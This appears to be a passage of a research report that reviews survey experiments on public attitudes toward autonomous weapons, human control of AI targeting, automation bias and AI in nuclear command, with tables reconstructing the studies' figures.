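*Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), an earlier version of the study, names four types, although it derives them from beliefs about morality and effectiveness. The table places those names where they best fit the 2026 scheme and gives an invented objection for each.

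| | Concern with the weapon itself | Concern with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct: no machine should decide to kill | Moral outcome: it will kill too many civilians |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: software is unreliable | Operational outcome: it will not help us win |

People who judge the weapon by its operational outcomes should be the easiest to persuade, since evidence that it wins battles removes their objection. Those who judge it by its moral outcomes should also respond to evidence, but about its effects on civilians. Technology sceptics might change their minds after years of reliable performance, though a single favourable statistic may not be enough. Evidence about performance should have no effect on people who object from moral instinct, who might accept the weapon only if a person made the decision to kill.

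The same scheme applies to supporters. Those in Carpenter's poll who wanted to protect troops cared about outcomes, and might change their minds if the weapons began to endanger those troops.

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, before an earlier version of their paper appeared in February 2020. They found that moral conviction was common, that people opposed the weapons for different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

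This last finding strengthens Carpenter's criticism of the 2015 experiment. The experiment's conditions covered the safety of American personnel and military effectiveness, which should matter most to people who reason from operational outcomes. They left out effects on civilians, which later proved especially important. The experiment may therefore have underestimated how much facts can change opinion, in either direction.

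The scheme also helps interpret the 2026 nine-country survey. Jungherr and colleagues deliberately left out opposition that depends on results, so their measure of principled opposition captures something close to moral instinct. People could oppose AI-assisted targeting because it might kill civilians and still score low on that measure.

Agreement with a moral statement also doesn't reliably show that an opinion is fixed. A respondent may agree that machines should never decide to kill because she assumes that they make more mistakes than people do. She would seem to object on principle, but she would change her mind if she learned that a particular machine made fewer mistakes.

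## Do people accept a machine that makes fewer mistakes?

If people reject autonomous weapons because a machine might kill the wrong person, they should change their minds when shown that it does so less often than a human. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this in a June 2022 drone experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Among Americans given no error figures, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone to the piloted one. When told that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians by mistake, most preferred the autonomous one.

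### The commander's choice

Respondents had to choose between a piloted and an autonomous drone for a United Nations strike on a suspected Boko Haram camp in a Nigerian village. Before choosing, they rated how much such operations matter to American security and said whether they approved of drone strikes abroad.

Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger, so the autonomous drone had no advantage in protecting soldiers, which was the main reason supporters gave in Carpenter's 2013 poll.

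Every group except the control group read each drone's percentage risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The researchers kept the percentages fairly low because respondents might have considered any strike with a high risk to civilians indiscriminate. They based the percentages partly on figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

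Respondents could say that the commander should use neither drone, but they then had to pick one. The main results therefore show which drone people prefer if the strike goes ahead, including people who wanted to call it off.

### From 7% to two-thirds

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the differences between groups as odds ratios, which can be converted to the share of people who chose the autonomous drone. In the control group, that share was 7%, or odds of 0.075 (7 divided by 93). The odds ratio for equal risk against control is 2.011, which gives odds of 0.151 and a share of about 13% (0.151 divided by 1.151). The ratio for a modestly safer machine against equal risk is 10.24, which gives odds of 1.55 and a share of 61%. The ratio for a much safer machine against a modestly safer one is 1.241, which gives odds of 1.92 and a share of 66%.

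These shares are slightly too low because the 7% is rounded. The article's sample sizes imply how many people were in each group, and only one set of whole numbers fits those sizes, the 7% and all the odds ratios:

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Group size | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 216 | 16 (7.4%) |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 (13.9%) |
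| Equal, and officers are accountable | 189 | 31 (16.4%) |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 188 | 117 (62.2%) |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 204 | 137 (67.2%) |

In this experiment, majority preference therefore depends on relative performance, and it switches to the machine somewhere between equal risk and a modest advantage. The 62.2% majority has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be the result of sampling error.

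Making the machine much safer added only 5 points, which could easily be chance. But the groups were small, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 14. A large safety advantage may well persuade some people who are not persuaded by a modest one.

The rise from 7.4% to 13.9% is also less certain than the subsequent jump to 62.2%. The rise is no longer statistically significant if the researchers exclude people who misremembered the risk figure, or if they weight the sample to resemble the American population, while the jump remains significant in both cases.

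No group read that the autonomous drone was more dangerous. Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz's experiment left out the weapons' drawbacks, and the same objection applies here. It matters less, though, because support in the control group was already so low that it could hardly fall further, and because most people seem to assume without being told that the machine is more dangerous.

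### What people assume about errors

The researchers gave the control version of the story to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. On average, they guessed about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. They then chose a drone, and those who thought the autonomous drone less risky were more likely to prefer it.

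The odds of choosing the machine were 3.6% higher for each percentage point by which a respondent's guesses were more favourable to it. At that rate, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds by about 1.9 (1.036 to the power of 18). This is close to the odds ratio of 2.0 in the main experiment for people told that the risks were equal. The agreement makes it more plausible that the small rise in the equal-risk group was real and came from correcting a belief about errors.

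The survey of guesses is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, though. People who dislike killing machines may guess a high error rate because of that dislike. Respondents also gave their guesses just before choosing a drone, which may have encouraged them to make a choice that fit their guess.

The control group's explanations also suggest that errors matter. Most of those who chose the piloted drone wrote about accidents or said humans were better at recognising civilians. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet."

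### The preference that remains at equal risk

Even when the risks were equal, 86% of respondents wanted the human pilot. If they had cared only about mistakes, they would probably have split about evenly between the two drones. The equal-risk figures raised the machine's share by 6.5 of the 43 points needed for an even split, which means they removed only about 15% of the aversion by this measure.

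This calculation probably understates how much beliefs about errors matter. Respondents who expected the machine to make many more mistakes may not have believed the risks were equal. And when two options are otherwise alike, even a weak preference for a human is enough to make someone choose one, so the 86% includes people with both weak and strong preferences.

The groups with unequal risks show more clearly how strong the preference is. Support for the machine was 48 points higher when the piloted drone was modestly riskier than when the risks were equal. For about half the sample, then, the preference for a human decision was apparently too weak to justify a modest extra risk to civilians. But 67 of the 204 people who read that the piloted drone was much riskier still chose it. Unless they disbelieved the figures, these people showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they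 preferred the human decision even though the machine performed better.

Something besides errors must explain their choice. In another supplementary survey, 1,037 Americans compared the two drones on eight points, from cost to human dignity. The researchers then analyzed about 160 respondents who had read no risk figures and had made the comparisons before choosing. These respondents were more likely to prefer the autonomous drone if they believed that it would misidentify fewer civilians, that it was more likely to accomplish the mission, or that killing by a computer program was more ethical than killing by a human. With so few respondents and eight overlapping beliefs, the analysis could easily have missed other beliefs that predicted the preference.

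Opponents of autonomous weapons cite moral objections more often than concerns about errors. In a 2020 international Ipsos survey discussed in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 66% of opponents said that delegating lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical failures. A person can sincerely object on moral grounds and still choose the machine when the alternative carries a greater risk of killing civilians.

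### Naming an accountable officer made no detectable difference

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap". They say it would be unfair to punish an officer for a killing the officer could neither foresee nor control, and that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility. Others reply that commanders and programmers remain responsible if they disregard the laws of war when they launch or design the weapon.

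To test whether this worry affects the public, one equal-risk version of the story also mentioned accountable officers. Among its readers, 16.4% chose the autonomous drone, compared with 13.9% of those who read only that the risks were equal. The difference is not statistically significant, and the researchers found no effect when they repeated the comparison with a larger sample.

However, the added sentence was a weak test of the argument. In the survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. Reading about accountable officers did not significantly change these views, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if something else did. The officers were also responsible whichever drone the commander used, which gave respondents little reason to think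 better of the autonomous one in particular.

There is better evidence that accountability had little influence on this choice. People who saw a responsibility gap were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than those who did not, and only 8 of the 216 control respondents mentioned responsibility when explaining their answer. The same researchers studied the separate question of how people assign blame after civilians have died in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022).

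### Human dignity had a weak link with the choice

According to the dignity argument, a machine treats its victim as a data point because it cannot understand what taking a life means. The victim also loses any chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. This objection would still apply if the machine had better sensors.

A month after the experiment, 836 of the original respondents answered three questions about dignity. They rated their agreement that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a government considering an automated method of executing prisoners, and said whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 6.

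People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was not significant after the researchers weighted the sample, or in the groups who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. The researchers conclude that many people set dignity aside when the machine endangers fewer civilians. That conclusion fits the large shift in the experiment, but each of those groups was so small that the researchers could have missed a modest link.

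The score is also a problem because someone who agrees that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans has almost stated a preference for the piloted drone, whatever they think about dignity. Part of the correlation therefore comes from asking people nearly the same question twice.

Asked directly about dignity, 71% of the 1,037 respondents in the supplementary survey saw no difference between the two drones. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* examines the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that what counts as disrespect depends partly on social convention, and that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for human life. The survey casts doubt on this argument because it suggests that most Americans do not think the robot less dignified than a remote pilot, though some may find both undignified.

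Some people still object on moral grounds. In the same survey, 41% considered it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to. One control respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and others mentioned compassion. None of them used the word "dignity", so campaigners who want to appeal to this intuition might do better to talk about human judgement and mercy than about dignity.

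### Would better machines create public demand?

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons could be hard to sustain. If the weapons prove better than human-operated systems at telling civilians from fighters, they write, "the public will support them", and demand for them might grow. They advise campaigners to combine warnings about accidents with moral arguments, since technical progress could make the warnings obsolete. They also acknowledge that the weapons may never become better than human-operated systems at making this distinction.

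The experiment shows only that most respondents prefer the less error-prone drone when a strike is going ahead and they have accepted, or at least read, the error figures. The pattern does not seem peculiar to Americans. A later study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that people in Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about risk. But respondents who chose the less dangerous of the two drones may not want the government to buy it, and some may have wanted no strike at all.

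Researchers also disagree about whether a machine that makes fewer mistakes will exist. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification and unintended harm to civilians, and describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that appear only under particular conditions.

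Such faults would make a low error rate in past operations a poor guide to performance in the next. A drone that rarely misidentifies people in open desert might do so often in a crowded town, especially if fighters there dress as civilians. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure that is straightforward to derive. Respondents in the experiment got one percentage for each drone and did not have to ask where or how it was measured.

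In a real war, people would probably hear conflicting figures. In 2016, Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf claimed that drones kill more civilians than manned aircraft do. *The Precision of Drones* (Barela and Plaw 2016) challenged the claim and the data behind the debate. The comparison sets drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities against manned strikes in more conventional wars, so a difference in civilian deaths may reflect the setting as well as the aircraft. Duck of Minerva describes another study that found drones more likely to harm civilians than manned aircraft. The study's data and full report were classified, so outsiders could not check the result.

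However, people might believe a machine is accurate without good evidence. CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, described a survey in which 60% of respondents thought drones were both more precise and more likely to launch air strikes than manned aircraft. CNAS called this belief untrue. A reputation for precision could therefore create support for autonomous weapons before anyone had shown that they were precise.

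But people can also distrust a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a target-identification task in which 45.1% of a public sample of 1,592 people rejected correct advice from an algorithm, as did 44.4% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These participants had to judge a particular piece of advice, whereas respondents in the drone experiment only had to compare two error rates. In a real war, the public would often face the harder task, because they would hear about a particular strike without knowing whether the machine had identified the target correctly.

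Accidents would test public support further. Psychologists have found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and forgive human errors more readily. The Patriot, a highly automated American air-defence system, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Respondents in the 2022 experiment were given the autonomous drone's error rate only as a percentage and saw no pictures of a mistaken strike.

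## What difference does a human in the loop make?

In the June 2022 drone experiment, 86% of Americans still chose the piloted drone when both drones were equally likely to kill civilians by mistake. Some may have wanted a person to make the decision for its own sake, while others may have expected the pilot to notice things a computer would miss. Surveys can help show which of these reasons matters more to people. To find out whether people actually catch a machine's mistakes, researchers have to give them a machine's advice and see when they overrule it.

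### Trust and blame follow the operator

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied the division of labour between human and machine, up to full machine autonomy, and measured support for using military force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

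The degree of autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. As autonomy increased, interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, fell, and people blamed the operator less. The reliability result suggests that Americans did not value the operator mainly as a safeguard against malfunctions, since they would then have thought the more autonomous systems clearly less reliable.

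This is hard to reconcile with Rosendorf and colleagues' survey, in which Americans guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify civilians more often than a piloted one. The format may explain the difference. Those respondents rated the two drones side by side, whereas people in a survey experiment normally read about only one weapon, so they have no human pilot to compare it with.

A person can trust an operator less and still want the strike to go ahead. The study's abstract lists support for using force among the things measured but gives results only for trust and blame, so the fall in interpersonal trust is not evidence that support fell too.

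The decline in blame suggests that the public sees something like the "responsibility gap" that worries philosophers. Yet in the drone experiment, naming accountable officers did not detectably change which drone people chose. People may notice that an autonomous weapon leaves nobody obvious to blame, but not see this as a reason to reject the weapon.

### A Japanese experiment found only a small preference for remote control

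In *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, Arai and Matsumoto (2023) asked people in Japan in June 2022 to imagine deciding whether Country A should send soldiers or autonomous weapons to fight in a city in Country B. If it sends soldiers, the casualties will be 10 of its own combatants, 100 enemy combatants and 100 enemy civilians. If it sends autonomous weapons, Country A will have no casualties and Country B will have 100 in total. The same respondents also made this choice with remotely operated weapons in place of autonomous ones, and with Japan in place of Country A.

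| Alternative to sending soldiers | Would use it | Would not | Difficult to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Country A | 48.8% | 24.0% | 27.2% |
| Remotely operated weapons, Country A | 57.1% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Autonomous weapons, Japan | 58.4% | 19.8% | 21.8% |

The survey results probably reflect a small preference for a human operator. Support was 8 points higher for remote weapons than for autonomous ones. Arai and Matsumoto describe this gap as not significant. Calculated from their counts, however, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if two separate groups of 445 people had answered. Because the same people answered both questions, the true probability is probably lower still. Replacing Country A with Japan raised support for autonomous weapons by nearly 10 points, slightly more than a human operator did.

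The sample is also unusual because the researchers kept only 445 of 1,200 responses, discarding those that failed checks on attention or on understanding what an autonomous weapon is. Even so, 37% of the remaining respondents believed that autonomous weapons would increase civilian casualties in Country B. This contradicts a literal reading of the story, in which soldiers would cause 100 civilian casualties and the weapons at most 100. Of the 165 people who expected an increase, 41% would still use the weapons, compared with 78% of the 153 who expected a decrease.

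When the 107 people who refused to use autonomous weapons were given a list of reasons, 51 chose human dignity, 31 chose the inability to hold a machine responsible, and only 13 chose the possibility of technical failure. Like the American results on trust, this suggests that many people who want a human involved are not thinking mainly of a safety check.

### How people can demand human control and still use the machine

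In March 2026, 73% of Americans in the poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation supported a rule requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. The Japanese result is consistent with this because the poll did not ask respondents to give up anything in return for human control. In the Japanese scenario, respondents who turned down the autonomous weapon had to send soldiers and accept 110 more casualties.

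The Japanese respondents also never had to choose between a remote weapon and an autonomous one. They compared each weapon with sending soldiers, so a person who slightly preferred remote control could accept both. In the American drone experiment, respondents chose between the two drones, so even a slight preference for the piloted one was enough to decide their answer.

The results may also differ because Japanese respondents play the decision-maker who orders the weapons into battle, and may feel that a human has already made the important decision. The poll question included an operator who approves the use of force, which suggests someone much closer to each attack. The two studies also differ in country and date, so it is impossible to tell how much of the contrast comes from the questions alone.

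An experiment could measure the value of human control by testing how much better a machine must perform before people accept it without a human. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered such a study of about 1,500 American adults, planned for May 15–29, 2026. One group of 375 would consider fully autonomous weapons, and another 375 would consider AI weapons under human oversight. The other half would consider AI judges in court.

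The registration describes a planned study and contains no results. Respondents would first choose between human decision-making and the AI system with no stated difference in outcomes. The AI's advantage would then rise from 1% to 30%, and up to 100% for those who keep refusing, until they accept it or prove to be "never-switchers". If people required a 10% improvement from the supervised weapon and 30% from the autonomous one, the difference would roughly measure how much they value supervision. The supervised version covers both a person who authorises each decision (in the loop) and one who can only override it (on the loop), so the study could not be used to compare the two.

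### How often do people defer to the machine?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to a machine's advice. In 2022, they tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study is unrelated to the 2026 nine-country survey of the same size.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. They learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

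In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer. The experiment randomly varied whether this teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or change it. They changed it in 23% of all rounds with advice, a figure Horowitz and Kahn call the rate of switching.

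The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They scored each participant on familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications), and combined the scores into an index of AI background. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant would switch after advice from the AI.

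| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more willing to follow it, while knowing a lot seems to make them more cautious. The estimates for the best-informed people are uncertain, though, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

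Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias. Changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible, so a lower switching rate isn't necessarily better. The AI in this experiment was right only about half the time, no better than chance, even when its description mentioned extensive testing. Participants who believed that description had good reason to follow the AI's advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether participants who had done badly during practice corrected a mistake or created one when they switched their answers on the AI's advice. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI apparently helped these participants tell good advice from bad.

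People who were less skilled at the task, and so less able to check the AI's advice, were also more likely to defer to it. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### An approver who does not judge

An operator can satisfy a rule requiring human approval of every strike by simply approving everything. Yet the March 2026 poll found almost equal support for required approval and for "meaningful human judgment". A government could probably win much of the public acceptance that human control brings by having a person approve each strike, even if that person lacks the time or knowledge to disagree. A survey could test this by telling some respondents that the operator spends an hour on each target and others that the operator spends a few seconds.

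A human who approves the machine's decisions in name only might also be blamed when it errs. Zwald and colleagues found that people blame the operator more when the machine has less autonomy. If the public assigns blame according to who formally made the decision, it may blame an operator who had no real chance to spot the machine's mistake.

The speed of military AI makes this concern more pressing. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that people have less chance to deliberate when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) gives an example in which human analysts identify 100 targets a year and an AI system generates 50 a day. A single reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes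 for each of the AI system's targets.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven to do with 20 people what a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war needed more than 2,000 to do. The 20 may still do more than approve what the software proposes. If Maven collates the intelligence, they may have as much time to make the decision as their predecessors had. But far fewer people now look at the evidence beforehand, so there are fewer chances for someone to notice an error.

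Early press reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets proposed by Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants. *What is Human in Judgment?* says this is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, much of the human judgement went into setting that level, before Lavender proposed any particular target. A survey question about an operator who approves each strike would not measure that judgement.

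More accurate machines could weaken the human check. Earlier research found that people more often rely too heavily on automation that is consistently accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies, perhaps because they stop looking for mistakes. Accuracy also persuaded most Americans to choose the autonomous drone, so the quality that makes a military AI acceptable to the public may make its supervisor less alert. Total harm could still fall, because a more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes for its supervisor to miss.

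Human crews can fail by relying too much on automation or by overriding it when it is right. In 2003, two incidents involving Patriot air-defence batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them to a series of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation's practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

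### Can training make the check effective?

Supporters of human oversight can reply that well-trained operators can avoid rubber-stamping. The best evidence for this comes from 236 West Point cadets who did the same aircraft task in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 members of the public from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

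The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex.

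Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser was trustworthy. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. A good supervisor should rely more on a proven system, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

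It is less clear that training produced these differences. Nobody assigned people at random to attend West Point, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways:

- They answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52%.
- They took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.
- They had volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.
- They were less inclined to think that AI is more accurate than humans.

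The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so this knowledge does not seem to explain why the cadets performed better. Their military training, their scepticism, or the kind of student West Point admits might explain it.

Cadets rejected the AI's correct advice about as often as the public did, but the reported rate of about 45% probably exaggerates both groups' distrust. The analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and anyone who then kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. 702 people playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would receive advice in about 1,560 rounds. The analysis includes 1,592, so it appears to count nearly all of the rounds with advice.

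### Can design make it effective?

Better design might help operators use advice critically. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports 2,015 participants. Participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

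Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with two colleagues, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias. These results count against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, equal approval rates show only that participants treated the two sources alike, and they could have trusted both too much. An explanation that persuades an operator to approve a strike is valuable only if the strike is justified.

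Trainee officers in Australia appear to have ignored AI labels altogether when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees on August 21 and September 18, 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, and decided whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips had labels imitating those of an object-recognition AI. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others.

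Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly affected whether trainees chose correctly, though a sample of 81 could easily have been too small to detect a modest effect. What the person in the clip was holding mattered much more. In one series of clips, trainees were considerably less likely to choose correctly when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. The correct choice with the camera was not to shoot, and accurate labels did not detectably help trainees make that choice.

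The trainees may have relied on their own eyes because the briefing had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Such a warning protects against automation bias, but if it leads operators to ignore the AI, they gain nothing from it. Operators would probably do better if they were told when a system fails, such as at night or in crowds, than if they were given a general warning that it sometimes does.

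Training and design may achieve little if the organisation discourages disagreement. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the resulting mistakes would come from senior commanders' decisions, not an operator's bias. Participants in the aircraft task had no commander waiting for an answer and no procedure to follow. They also risked nothing by overruling the machine, unlike an officer with minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack is real.

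## What do people think of AI in nuclear command?

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that passing it on could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation.

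In a nuclear crisis, AI could judge whether an attack is under way (as Petrov did), advise a leader on how to respond, or launch the weapons. Someone could accept AI for warning or advice but reject it for launching, so a poll would have to ask about each task separately.

### Almost nobody has asked the public

No national poll seems to have asked directly about AI in nuclear warning, advice or launch. The closest evidence comes from questions about other weapons. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, respondents found it fairly appropriate for AI to search satellite images or suggest attack options. These uses resemble nuclear warning and advice, but mistakes in them are less likely to start a nuclear war.

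No poll appears to have measured opposition to a nuclear launch ordered by a machine. The closest result is from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (March 2026), in which 57% of the sample rejected weapons that decide on their own to take a life, and 46% of the sample rejected them strongly. Opposition to a machine-ordered nuclear launch is probably higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put more direct questions to 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control the systems of nuclear command, control and communications. Those systems do more than launch weapons, so a few experts may insist on a human decision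 to launch but accept AI control of other functions.

Forty-two experts on nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons answered a separate set of questions. When asked for the three greatest risks of AI in nuclear weapon systems, 62% included wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Both can occur even when a human makes the final decision, so these experts still worried about AI advice despite near-unanimous support for that rule.

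The experts' answers are a poor guide to what the public thinks, because most people know little about nuclear procedures. A good public poll would have to explain the three tasks first. A University of Maryland (2019) survey of 2,264 registered voters used this approach for other nuclear policies. It took 25 to 30 minutes and described the weapons and current debates before asking for opinions.

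### Will people follow a false warning?

People who want a human to make the decision may still follow a machine's recommendation. *AI-nuclear integration*, an online summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a test of this with 113 people, apparently in 2024. Participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

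Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, but the student had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how reliable the AI was. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

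The summary gives the total number of participants and the percentage of each group that launched. Only one set of whole numbers fits:

| Experience in the first four crises | Group size | Launched in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| AI roughly right every time | 35 | 11 (31.4%) |
| AI badly wrong once | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |

People who had seen the AI succeed four times were more than three times as likely to launch as people without the AI. A single earlier failure removed this effect. That is encouraging for training, because instructors could show operators a serious error before they have to rely on the system.

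The result also fits a concern about early warning that the defence analyst Paul Scharre raised in Breaking Defense (2025). An AI might predict events accurately in peacetime and win the trust of the people watching it, then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

However, the difference between the groups depends on eight people. If two of the 11 who launched had not done so, the difference between their group and the one without AI would not be statistically significant by a standard chi-square test. The participants had an average age of 27, 68% were men, and 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. They faced only one false alarm, and launching had no consequences for them.

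The experiment also lacked a group that received the same advice from a human, so it can't show whether participants deferred to machines in particular or would have followed any adviser who had been right four times. Real officers could be more careful because of the stakes, or more deferential because they have worked with a reliable system for years.

### How people feel about one president deciding

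In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Surveys about this rule at least show whether people are comfortable leaving the decision to so few people. *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* (El Baz) reports that 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the rule in a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, apparently from 2023.

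Most people wanted several institutions to influence nuclear policy. In the poll, 77% thought military leaders should have a great deal or a fair amount of influence, 71% said this of the president, and 70% of Congress. People who want more humans involved seem unlikely to welcome a system that removes humans entirely. They might accept an AI that checks a president's judgement, but the poll had no question about that.

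Attitudes to sole authority also depend on who is president. Under Joe Biden, a Democrat, 73% of Republicans were uncomfortable with the rule, compared with 48% of Democrats. El Baz suggested that this gap might reverse under a Republican. A later poll supports this, although it measured trust in the president, not attitudes to the rule. According to AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026), 92% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had little or no trust in Donald Trump's ability to make the right decisions on nuclear weapons. AP-NORC interviewed 1,133 adults from February 19 to 23, 2026. Answers to a question about an AI adviser could also depend on who is president, since some people might prefer almost any check on a president they distrust.

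UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes a survey of 750 veterans and serving personnel from June 9 to 23, 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Only 32% thought the president should keep sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Another 47% would permit their use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21% would never permit it.

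These options combine two questions, who decides and when nuclear use is justified. Of the respondents who favoured limits, 44% wanted a second authority to approve a launch. If the respondents who favoured limits were the 47% who chose limited use, only about a fifth of the whole sample wanted a second authority. The 68% who did not support sole authority therefore shouldn't be counted as supporters of a shared decision.

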